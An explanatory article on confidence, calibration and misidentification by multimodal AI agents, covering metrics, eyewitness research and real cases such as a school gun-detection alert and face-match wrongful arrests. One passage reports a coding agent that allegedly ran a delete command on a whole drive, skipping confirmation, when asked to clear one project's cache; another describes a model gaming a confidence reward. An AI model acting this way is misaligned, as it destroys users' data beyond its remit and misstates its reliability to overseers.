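# Confidence and error when multimodal AI agents identify people and objects

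## What does it mean for an agent to identify something, and to be calibrated about it?

A multimodal AI agent takes in images or video as well as language, and can act through a robot, vehicle or computer, or by sending an alert that people act on. Many of its actions depend on entity identification, which means deciding which particular person or object something is, or that it is none of the candidates. The agent may give a confidence for that decision, which is its estimate of the chance that the decision is right. People use this estimate to decide when to let the agent go ahead, so it matters whether the estimate is accurate.

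Suppose an owner tells a household robot to throw away "the old medicine bottle". Two brown bottles stand on the shelf with their labels facing the wall. One expired last year, and the other holds this month's heart tablets. The robot's vision model can recognise both as medicine bottles, but not which one the owner means. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robot agents hold back when they should, contains nearly the same case, in which the instruction is to move "the bottle", two similar bottles are in view, and a good response is to ask which one. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) calls this situation instance ambiguity, and calls acting without asking "hazardous guesswork".

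Asking the person is not always the right remedy, though. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a robot arm on tabletop tasks, including some with look-alike medicines, and distinguished two kinds of missing information. Sometimes the evidence exists but the camera has not seen it, as when a label faces the wall, and the robot can resolve this by moving the camera. Sometimes the robot has seen everything and still cannot know which medicine the person wants, which only the person can resolve. A single confidence figure for "this bottle" combines both kinds of uncertainty, so nobody can tell from the figure alone which kind is keeping it low.

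### Kinds of identification

Category recognition means identifying what kind of thing an image shows. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tests it in three formats: the model names the object freely, picks from four options that always include the correct one, or picks from 1,000 class names. A model could score perfectly in every format and still be unable to tell apart the two bottles on the medicine shelf, because both belong to the same category.

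Telling the bottles apart is instance-level recognition, which *IIR-VLM* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as distinguishing individual instances and not just general categories. Its example is a home camera that has to tell the family's pet from the neighbour's similar-looking one. A model can pick the right instance through category recognition alone when the wrong candidates are easy to rule out, but this fails when they look alike. In one example from *NearID* (2026), a vision-language model judging identity gave a full score of 1.00 to a different spacecraft that resembled the right one.

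Instance-level tasks differ in how many candidates there are and in whether "none of these" is an allowed answer. Verification has one candidate and a yes-or-no question: is this the bottle in the photograph that the owner took last week? Choice among candidates, or closed-set identification, starts from a query image $q$ and a gallery of enrolled images $g_1,\dots,g_k$. An encoder $f$ turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software returns the closest match:

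$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_i\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f(q),f(g_i)\big)$$

An argmax always returns something. If the owner threw the old bottle out yesterday, this formula will pick the heart tablets.

Open-set identification allows for that possibility. Its clearest definition comes from face recognition, where Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, set out how the US standards agency NIST scores a "watch list" search. The system compares a face with everyone on the list and raises an alarm only if the best similarity score reaches a threshold $t$. Evaluators then need two numbers. The detection and identification rate is the share of listed people whose own entry scores at least $t$ and ranks high enough, usually first. The false alarm rate covers the set $P_N$ of people who are not on the list at all:

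$$P_{FA}(t)=\frac{|\{p\in P_N:\ \max_i s_{ip}\ge t\}|}{|P_N|}$$

where $s_{ip}$ is the similarity between person $p$ and list entry $i$. Grother and colleagues show that the simpler tasks are special cases. Cut the list to one entry and the watch list becomes verification. Lower the threshold without limit and it becomes closed-set identification, in which every stranger sets off an alarm. In other words, closed-set identification is an open-set system with all its caution switched off.

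A test in which the right answer is always present cannot measure false alarms. Test makers can easily build one that does. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) takes multiple-choice questions about videos and replaces the correct option with "None of the above."

### From camera image to action

In the system that Lee, Mo and Han (2025) describe in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, the owner supplies about five photographs of a personal cup. When the command "bring my cup" arrives, the software extracts the category word "cup", and an object detector draws a candidate box round everything in the camera image that looks like a cup. An encoder converts each box and each photograph into a vector, and the software computes a similarity score for every pairing of box and photograph. Each photograph counts as one vote for the box most similar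 to it. The software selects the box with the most votes, using average similarity to break ties. It then tints that cup red in the robot's camera image and changes the instruction to "the red cup", because the general-purpose control model that moves the robot is poor at interpreting "my". The control model then picks up the red cup.

The uncertainty is lost at the vote, because a five–nil result and a three–two result produce the same red tint and the same sentence. Suppose the owner's cup is in the dishwasher and a guest's cup stands alone on the table. All five photographs vote for the guest's cup because it is the only candidate. The low similarity scores could have raised doubt, but the matching step does not pass them on. This case will occur in real kitchens, but Lee and colleagues did not design for it, and in their tests the owner's object is present.

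Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) named the general problem in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. One component of an agent compares several options but passes on only its choice, as a line of text, a tool call or a filled-in field. That output looks the same whether the choice was nearly tied or certain, and its tidy format makes the choice look more reliable than it was. In their experiments, passing on an uncertainty signal with the choice reduced downstream overconfidence in every model tested.

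The same happens in robotics. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) criticizes earlier robot systems for treating a vision-language model's output as an oracle's, "queried once, trusted implicitly, never verified". Verification here means checking afterwards whether the action worked. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen, Yang and colleagues surveyed in *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), only three explicitly assess it. They also list irreversibility among the things that change when an agent moves from software to a body. For example, a deleted file is easier to restore than tablets thrown out with last week's rubbish.

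An agent can carry the probabilities forward instead. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe a robot that has to put a book on a shelf. A radio sits behind its gripper, the vision model takes the radio for the book, and the robot drives off to the shelf holding nothing. Their alternative asks the model whether the statement "the book is in the gripper" is true, and reads the probabilities of the possible replies instead of the reply itself:

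$$p=\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}}+p_{\text{false}}}$$

If the most likely reply is a third one, meaning "not enough evidence", the method sets $p$ to 0.5. The planner then looks for a plan that works in enough of the possible situations that their probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With $p=0.6$ and a required total of 0.9, the plan has to work whether or not the gripper is empty.

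### Stated and internal confidence

The number that an agent carries forward can come from two places. Stated confidence is the certainty that a model expresses in words or figures. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, elicits it by prompting for an answer together with a whole number from 0 to 100. Internal confidence is a score that the evaluator reads from the model's own probabilities. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability; Ferdous averages these over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

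$$\text{internal confidence}=\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_T}{T}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer, $p_2$ the probability it gave to the second, and so on, each conditioned on the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens. Outsiders often cannot compute this for a proprietary model because its maker may not release the probabilities.

The average can also hide uncertainty about the word that identifies the object. Suppose the answer is "the left bottle", with probabilities of 0.99, 0.55 and 0.99 for its three words. The mean is 0.84, which suggests fairly high confidence, but the model gave a probability of only 0.55 to "left", the one word that identifies which bottle is meant.

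### Calibration and discrimination

Let $C$ be the confidence in an answer, and let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if $\Pr(Z=1\mid C=c)=c$ at every level $c$ that occurs. For example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Calibration describes a set of answers, not a single answer. An agent that is well calibrated on one set of images may not be on another, such as one where the target is missing.

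Discrimination, unlike calibration, is about whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute level. The invented table below shows how much the two can differ. Two systems give the same answers for the same ten objects, nine of them correctly, and differ only in confidence.

| Answer | Correct? | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 80% |
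| 3 | yes | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | yes | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | yes | 90% | 80% |
| 6 | **no** | 90% | 60% |
| 7 | yes | 90% | 80% |
| 8 | yes | 90% | 60% |
| 9 | yes | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | yes | 90% | 60% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

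System A's answers all fall in one bin, with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, a perfect score. System B gives six answers at 80% confidence, all correct (a gap of 0.20), and four at 60%, three of them correct (a gap of 0.15). Its ECE is $0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.15=0.18$, which is a poor score.

AUROC measures discrimination. The most usable definition, from *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Answer 6 is the only error, so there are nine pairs here. For System A, all nine are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for chance. For System B, the right answer has the higher confidence in six pairs and ties in three, so its AUROC is $(6+1.5)/9\approx0.83$.

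Suppose the owner wants to check doubtful cases in person and sets the confidence threshold at 70%. System B acts on six objects, gets all six right, and hands over the other four, including its mistake. System A acts on everything. If the owner raises the threshold to 95%, System A hands over everything. No threshold separates System A's one error from its correct identifications, even though the system is perfectly calibrated.

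The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j-z_j)^2$$

Lower is better. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected score at confidence $c$ is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $c=p$. A system cannot improve its expected score by shading its confidence up or down. In the table, A scores 0.090 and B scores 0.108, so A still comes out ahead. Splitting the score into parts shows why:

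$$\mathrm{BS}=\text{reliability error}-\text{resolution}+\bar{z}(1-\bar{z})$$

Reliability error is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the confidence levels. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy $\bar{z}$. A's score is $0-0+0.09$, and B's is $0.033-0.015+0.09$. Poor calibration worsens B's score by 0.033, while separating its more accurate answers from its less accurate ones improves it by 0.015.

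B's fault is easier to fix. Relabelling its 80% confidence as 100% and its 60% as 75% reduces its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.075, and leaves its AUROC unchanged. Ten answers are too few to justify doing this in practice. Relabelling cannot help A, because A gives every answer the same confidence, which cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

Some real systems behave like System A. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) describes a vision-language model whose stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of only 0.56. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out that even a model with 30% accuracy has an ECE near zero if it states 30% confidence on every item. Training can push a model toward this behaviour. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a reward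 that subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model only shifted its stated confidence among a few favoured values to fit its average accuracy.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, since overconfident and underconfident answers in a wide bin can cancel out. Confidence signals with similar ECEs can also differ in important ways. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three signals had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate statistically, yet one had more than double the resolution of another. This comparison is rough because the signals covered partly different questions. *CALIBER* (2026) sensibly reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

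### Witnesses and signal detection

Eyewitness researchers have studied this problem in humans for decades. A witness at a police lineup looks at several candidates, picks one or rejects them all, and says how confident they are. People who did not see the crime then act on the answer. The stakes are also similar. *A perceptual scaling approach to eyewitness identification* (Gepshtein, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that misidentification accounts for 70% of verified wrongful convictions. But a witness works from a fading memory, while an agent may have a sharp reference photograph, so findings about witnesses are only hypotheses about agents until someone tests them on agents.

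Gepshtein and colleagues also note that a witness's pick mixes two things, the strength of the memory and how strong a match the witness demands before choosing. Signal detection theory pulls these apart. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, start with the simplest case, in which police show the witness one suspect. The face produces some strength of match with memory. Guilty suspects tend to produce stronger matches than innocent ones, but not always: the witness may have seen the culprit badly, and some innocent people happen to look right. Plotted as two bell curves, the strengths overlap. The distance between the peaks, in units of their common standard deviation $\sigma$, is d-prime:

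$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{foil}}}{\sigma}$$

A "foil" is any face that is not the culprit's. The curves of match strength for guilty and innocent faces overlap, so no cut-off separates the two perfectly. The witness still needs one, called the criterion, and says yes to any match above it. The hit rate is the share of the guilty curve above the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of the innocent curve above it.

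If $d'=1.5$ and the criterion is halfway between the peaks, the witness identifies 77% of guilty suspects and 23% of innocent ones. Raising the criterion to the guilty peak lowers these figures to 50% and 7%. The witness is now more cautious, but $d'$ is still 1.5 because their memory is no better. Confidence can be represented by adding stricter criteria above the first. The witness says yes hesitantly when a match clears only the lowest criterion, and with certainty when it clears them all.

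A lineup adds fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025) assume in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* that the witness finds the strongest match, picks that person if the match exceeds the criterion, and otherwise rejects the lineup. Software that compares its top similarity score with a threshold follows the same rule, so the terms of signal detection theory apply to it too, but each system needs to be checked for whether its scores form two bell curves.

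The two fields also use the ROC curve to measure different things. In lineup research, $d'$ and the area under the ROC curve measure how well a witness separates guilty people from innocent ones, while the AUROC in the ten-answer table measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A robot that almost never confuses medicine bottles could have a very large $d'$, but if it gave every answer 90% confidence, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

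## What harm have confident misidentifications done?

Mistaken identifications by software have led to armed police stops, months in jail for innocent people, and deaths. In one of the best-documented cases, four teenagers were waiting for a lift home from football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating crisps. The school uses Omnilert's Gun Detect program to search its security video for objects resembling firearms, and at 7:04 p.m. the program flagged Allen. The students sued in November 2026 and, according to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, allege that the program put the probability of a gun at 90%.

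Gun Detect does category recognition, and alerts that score above a threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who reviewed this one and forwarded it. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that it went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police. Only a few of them were responsible for judging it. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the alert between 7:05 and 7:06 and cancelled it. Other administrators receive alerts only for awareness, and the school system's procedure treats a cancelled alert as closed.

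But the principal had opened the original alert, and at 7:17 reported it to the school's police officer. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, "responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". If the students are right about the 90%, there was a one-in-ten chance, by the software's estimate, that there was no gun, but the report that reached the patrol officer no longer included that uncertainty. It was lost as people passed the message on, the same loss that Shi and colleagues described between software components.

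*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the students' account of the next few minutes. Eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran at them from at least six police cars. The officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them, searched them and found no weapon. One officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had not seen the cancellation when acting on the alert, which colleagues had cancelled eleven minutes earlier. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, then paused it and zoomed in on the student's hand. The cancellation came in a separate text, which someone studying an enlarged image on a phone could easily miss. The principal reported noticing it only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the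 school grounds. The students' complaint alleges that the principal failed to acknowledge the cancellation and sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff read them in Omnilert's app instead of by text. The students want more. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, they are asking the court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. It did both, but the process still led to children being handcuffed.

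### What the 90% was worth

The inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring stage filtered out 96% of the objects that its Gun Detect software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, 10,000 initial flags produce 400 alerts and fewer than four police notifications.

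The students' lawyers read this as a false positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that this is too high, since some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also combine alerts with all confidence scores, so they cannot show whether the software's 90% is calibrated. Still, knowing only that fewer than one alert in a hundred had needed the police would have given a principal good reason to call the safety office first.

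Even a decent detector would probably have a low yield here. The district runs about 9,500 cameras, and real guns almost never appear in front of them, so mistakes that are rare per image still add up to the thousands of alerts staff have received since 2023.

People also disagree about what the software got wrong. The inspector general concluded that it reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the crisp packet alone. The hand was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems in the image. All four boys are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects racial bias. The inspector general found no bias, and The Banner's explanation is that the software does not consider race or gender. This is a weak reason, because a detector that receives no information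 about race can still raise more false alarms for people with darker skin, for example if dark hands and dark objects are harder to separate in poor light. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would show whether this happens.

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over the opposite error. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, at Antioch High School in Nashville. A student injured in the attack alleges that Omnilert's software was running and failed to identify the handgun before the shooting started. No court has ruled on this. The student also accuses the company of not properly disclosing limits on camera placement, lighting, distance and how visible the weapon is. Lowering the threshold would catch some guns that the software now misses but would also send armed police to more people who have no gun, and it would not help when the camera cannot see the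 weapon.

### Arrests after face searches

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her case depends on which photograph the police searched.

A woman had used a fake identity card in frauds at several banks around Fargo, and surveillance cameras had filmed her. According to Lipps's complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on the fake card through face recognition software. It returned a picture of Lipps from social media as a potential lead. West Fargo passed this lead to Fargo's detectives at their request. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said the detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also run the surveillance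 photographs through the software, as quoted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

The software was used to identify the face on the card, but the detectives took its result as identifying the woman at the bank counter. As Zibolski observed, people who use fake cards do not always put their own face on them. Calibration cannot prevent this kind of mistake. Even if a 99% confidence score for the face on the card being Lipps's had been justified, it would have been very little evidence of who was at the counter.

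Lipps alleges that she looked unlike the woman in the surveillance footage, with a different build, features and tattoos. A Fargo detective nevertheless requested a warrant, and US marshals arrested her in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. A Tennessee jail held her for several months, partly because of alleged probation violations from an unrelated earlier matter, so the face match does not account for all of that time. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond she could not pay. She was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. By then she had lost her home and her car.

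In March 2026 the Fargo police department was still saying that it had used the right safeguards. Zibolski learned that month that nobody had searched the surveillance photographs, and he sent them to the state's database. He then apologised for the effect on public trust but not to Lipps, saying the investigation was still open. He also banned his officers from using other departments' face recognition. His interim successor, Travis Stefonowicz, told A&E Crime + Investigation that "our initial investigation could have been more complete" and that the department had since adopted a formal policy.

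Police in Fargo built a warrant on the match. West Fargo's police, a few miles away, had the same match from the same software but treated it as a lead and did not seek charges. They told MPR News that their detectives lacked the evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their own city. Lipps is suing Fargo for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December.

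Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, accused a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that software had matched an image of the suspect to Dillon's photograph, and that police treated the match as the key evidence against his account. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought against the department and others.

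Dillon's alibi should have made the police doubt the match. A face search can return a closest match even if the culprit is not in the gallery. The top result is then a look-alike non-match, the stored face of another person who most resembles the culprit, and that person could live anywhere the gallery covers. A man who closely resembles the suspect but was 300 miles away is the kind of result to expect from a failed search. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, complains more broadly that police in the area treated candidates as probable cause for an arrest rather than as leads to investigate.

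The ACLU of Georgia lists Dillon and Beau Burgess, whom Orlando police arrested in August 2025, among more than a dozen people whom US police have wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition. (The ACLU dates Dillon's arrest to August 2024 and CBS News dates it to 2023, and they give different first names for him.) A list like this cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran over the same years or how many led to the right person, and a wrongful arrest is listed only if somebody notices the mistake.

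The best-known early cases come from Detroit. In January 2020 the city's police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor surveillance image to an old driving licence photograph of him. Police had then shown a photo lineup that included him to a security contractor, who picked him despite having seen the thief only in the same footage. When Williams sued in 2021, supporters of the technology described his arrest as an isolated mistake.

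In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A facial recognition search had returned an old police photograph of her, and the victim then picked her out of a lineup. Prosecutors dropped the case about a month later.

In both arrests, the witness's identification was much weaker support for the face match than it seemed. The search had selected Williams and Woodruff because they resembled the person on camera, so a witness was likely to find them familiar too. Researchers have since studied this problem in experiments.

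### Cases where the machine set the pace

People had minutes or weeks to catch the error in the school and police cases, but about five seconds when a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the car's data in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

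The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", and then switched between those labels several times. With 2.6 seconds left it labelled her a bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it kept treating her as a newly detected object, and often a stationary one, while she walked steadily across the road.

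With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that she was in the car's path and that the car could not steer round her. Uber's engineers, worried about violent braking for false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before reacting in such an emergency. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety board named the inattention of the human operator, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety practices.

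The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty that the software had no way to use. At each moment it acted on the current label and ignored the earlier ones. It didn't need the right label to avoid the crash, since a car should slow down for any vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian moving into its lane. A rule to slow down whenever a large object with a changing label approached the car's path might have saved her.

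In a military case, people made the opposite mistake and acted on a label too soon. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the board of inquiry findings that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the jet had not answered the radio signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, probably because of a fault. The inquiry also found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required.

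The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The system used fixed rules and no machine learning, so it counts as AI only under a broad definition, but time pressure and trust in the system would affect a crew in much the same way with a modern classifier.

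An agent that is unsure cannot assume that doing nothing is always safe. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, but Herzberg died because the system waited. The agent has to work out which mistake would be worse in its situation.

Language-model agents have also acted on the wrong target, though this example involves files rather than a camera. In December 2025, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that a user had asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a project's cache. According to the user, the agent ran the delete command on the top level of a drive instead of the project's folder, with a setting that skips confirmation. The evidence is the user's account and the agent's own messages, so it is weaker than an official investigation. It does show how quickly an error can lead to action when the same component picks the target and runs the command.

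### Where the errors became actions

The cases fall into groups according to who, or what, turned the mistaken identification into an act.

| Who or what acted | Case | The step that did the damage | Contrary evidence available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person passed on an alert | Kenwood | The principal reported it to police | Officials had already cancelled it |
| Police relied on a face match | Lipps | A detective requested a warrant | Surveillance footage of the suspect, who Lipps says looked different |
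| Police relied on a face match | Dillon | Police arrested him | His alibi |
| Police relied on a match and a lineup | Woodruff | Police arrested her | She was visibly pregnant |
| A crew acted on a label | Tornado | The crew fired a missile | A flight path that would soon have changed the label |
| Software acted on a label | Uber | The car did not brake in time | The label kept changing |
| An agent acted on its own choice | Antigravity | The agent ran a delete command | The user had asked about one project only |

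In the first five rows, a narrow detector or matching program produced an output and a person decided what to do about it. These cases show how people treat a machine's identification, which matters for any agent whose alerts go to people. None of the programs was a multimodal agent, and the cases don't show how often such agents will misidentify people or objects.

At Kenwood, officials caught the software's mistake within two minutes of the alert by looking at the picture, but other people in the chain still brought armed police to the school. An agent with the power to call the police directly at 7:04 would have removed both the officials' correction and the principal's error.

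## When does an eyewitness's confidence predict accuracy?

A witness who picks the suspect from a fair police lineup and immediately says they are certain is usually right. Their certainty months later in court is a much weaker sign that they are right. Psychologists took about forty years to establish both facts, and for much of that time many of them thought confidence barely predicted accuracy.

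### From correlations to accuracy at each level of confidence

By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them, as Wixted and Wells note in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017). Nearly all of these witnesses were highly confident at trial.

Early laboratory research seemed to show that an eyewitness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In the late 1970s, psychologists began showing volunteers a staged crime and then a lineup, and calculating the correlation between the volunteers' confidence and whether their answers were right. Most correlations fell between 0 and 0.2. Courts eventually took this research into account. Georgia's Supreme Court advised judges in 2005 to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, and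 New Jersey's 2012 jury instructions called confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

The early studies calculated the correlation between confidence and accuracy across all witnesses, including those who had rejected the lineup. In 1995, Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler combined 30 experiments, looked only at witnesses who had picked someone, and found an average correlation of 0.41. A year later, Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that this figure could also be misleading, because the correlation can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated.

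Suppose half of a group of witnesses say they are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, while the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time. Their calibration is perfect, but the correlation is only 0.22. If half say 40% and half say 100%, again with perfect calibration, it rises to 0.65. For perfectly calibrated witnesses, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_Z}$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of their confidence and $\sigma_Z$ is that of their scores, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A low correlation may therefore mean only that most witnesses felt about equally sure. It doesn't answer a juror's question, which is how often witnesses are right when they are as sure as this one.

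Calibration analysis, which plots accuracy at each level of confidence, comes closer to answering this question than a correlation does. In Brewer and Wells's 2006 experiment, witnesses who picked someone with 0–20% confidence were right 26.6% of the time, and those with 90–100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time. The correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same data were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people witnesses tried to identify.

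These figures count every filler pick as an error. That is fair to ask of a witness, but police already know that the fillers are innocent and will not charge them. A court deals only with witnesses who picked the suspect. In 2015 the psychologist Laura Mickes therefore introduced the confidence-accuracy curve, which plots suspect identification accuracy at each level of confidence $c$:

$$\text{suspect identification accuracy}=\frac{G_c}{G_c+I_c}$$

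Here $G_c$ and $I_c$ are the numbers of guilty and innocent suspects whom witnesses picked with confidence $c$. The formula excludes filler picks.

Wixted and Wells used this measure to reanalyse the published experiments. Across 15 studies with a 100-point confidence scale, witnesses who identified a suspect with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 50% that guessing would usually give. Those with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time, and no study's average was below 94.2%. Wixted and Wells also obtained the data from three of the experiments in the 1995 review. In those three, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.37, but accuracy at the highest level of confidence was 97.0%.

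Much of the improvement from about 85% to 97% comes from the change of measure. Suppose witnesses make 100 confident picks from fair six-person lineups. Of these, 85 are of the culprit and 15 are of innocent people in lineups without the culprit. About a sixth of the 15 mistakes, or 2.5, will be picks of the innocent suspect, and the rest will be picks of fillers. Suspect identification accuracy leaves out the filler picks, so it is $85/87.5$, or 97%, even though the witnesses are no better than before.

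### What the claim covers

Wixted and Wells conclude that confidence and accuracy are strongly related, and confident picks of the suspect are "remarkably accurate", when an adult picks the suspect the first time police test their memory, before anything has contaminated it, and the lineup meets five conditions. The lineup must contain only one suspect, who must not stand out from the fillers. Police must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. The officer running the lineup must not know which person is the suspect, and must record the witness's confidence immediately. Wixted and Wells add that an initial pick made with low confidence is error-prone however well or badly the police ran the lineup.

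The claim does not extend to witnesses who reject the lineup, whose confidence is a much weaker guide to accuracy. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* likewise limits the relationship to witnesses who pick someone. An AI agent also has to be able to answer "none of these", and the witness research gives developers no reason to assume that its confidence in that answer will be as informative as its confidence in a pick.

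According to signal detection theory, confidence should predict accuracy because few innocent faces match the witness's memory well enough to pass the criterion for certainty. In a simplified example from Wixted and Wells, in which witnesses judge one face at a time, 37% of guilty faces and 2% of innocent ones pass that criterion. If guilty and innocent faces are equally common, certain identifications are right $37/39$ of the time, or 95%. Another 13% of guilty faces and 9% of innocent ones pass only the lowest criterion, so hesitant identifications are right 59% of the time.

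Confidence predicts accuracy as long as it comes from the match between the face and the memory of the crime. By the time of a trial, it often has other sources. In 1985, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who had raped her. The jury convicted him largely on her testimony, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. But when she first saw his photograph in a lineup, Thompson had hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." Police then gave her feedback that made her more confident. In 2000 she wrote that she had been completely confident at that first lineup, so asking witnesses at trial to remember their original confidence doesn't solve the problem.

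Repetition can raise confidence even if nobody gives feedback. A witness may see the same suspect in a photograph, at a hearing and at trial, and the face grows more familiar each time. If the witness mistakes that familiarity for memory of the crime, they can become certain about an innocent person. An agent might have a similar problem if it saved an image of the first person it picked and used that as its new reference. Later images of that person would then match strongly whether or not the first pick was right. This is an inference from the witness research, which did not test agents.

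### Why an agent cannot discard its filler picks

Ayala, Smith and Wells tested witness confidence in an unusually large sample of 6,230 participants. Each participant saw a mock crime online at one of five simulated viewing distances, then a six-person lineup with or without the culprit. The faces appeared either all at once or one after another. All the fillers fitted the culprit's description, and the instructions warned that the culprit might be absent. No officer was present to influence the participants, who rated their confidence immediately on a 100-point scale.

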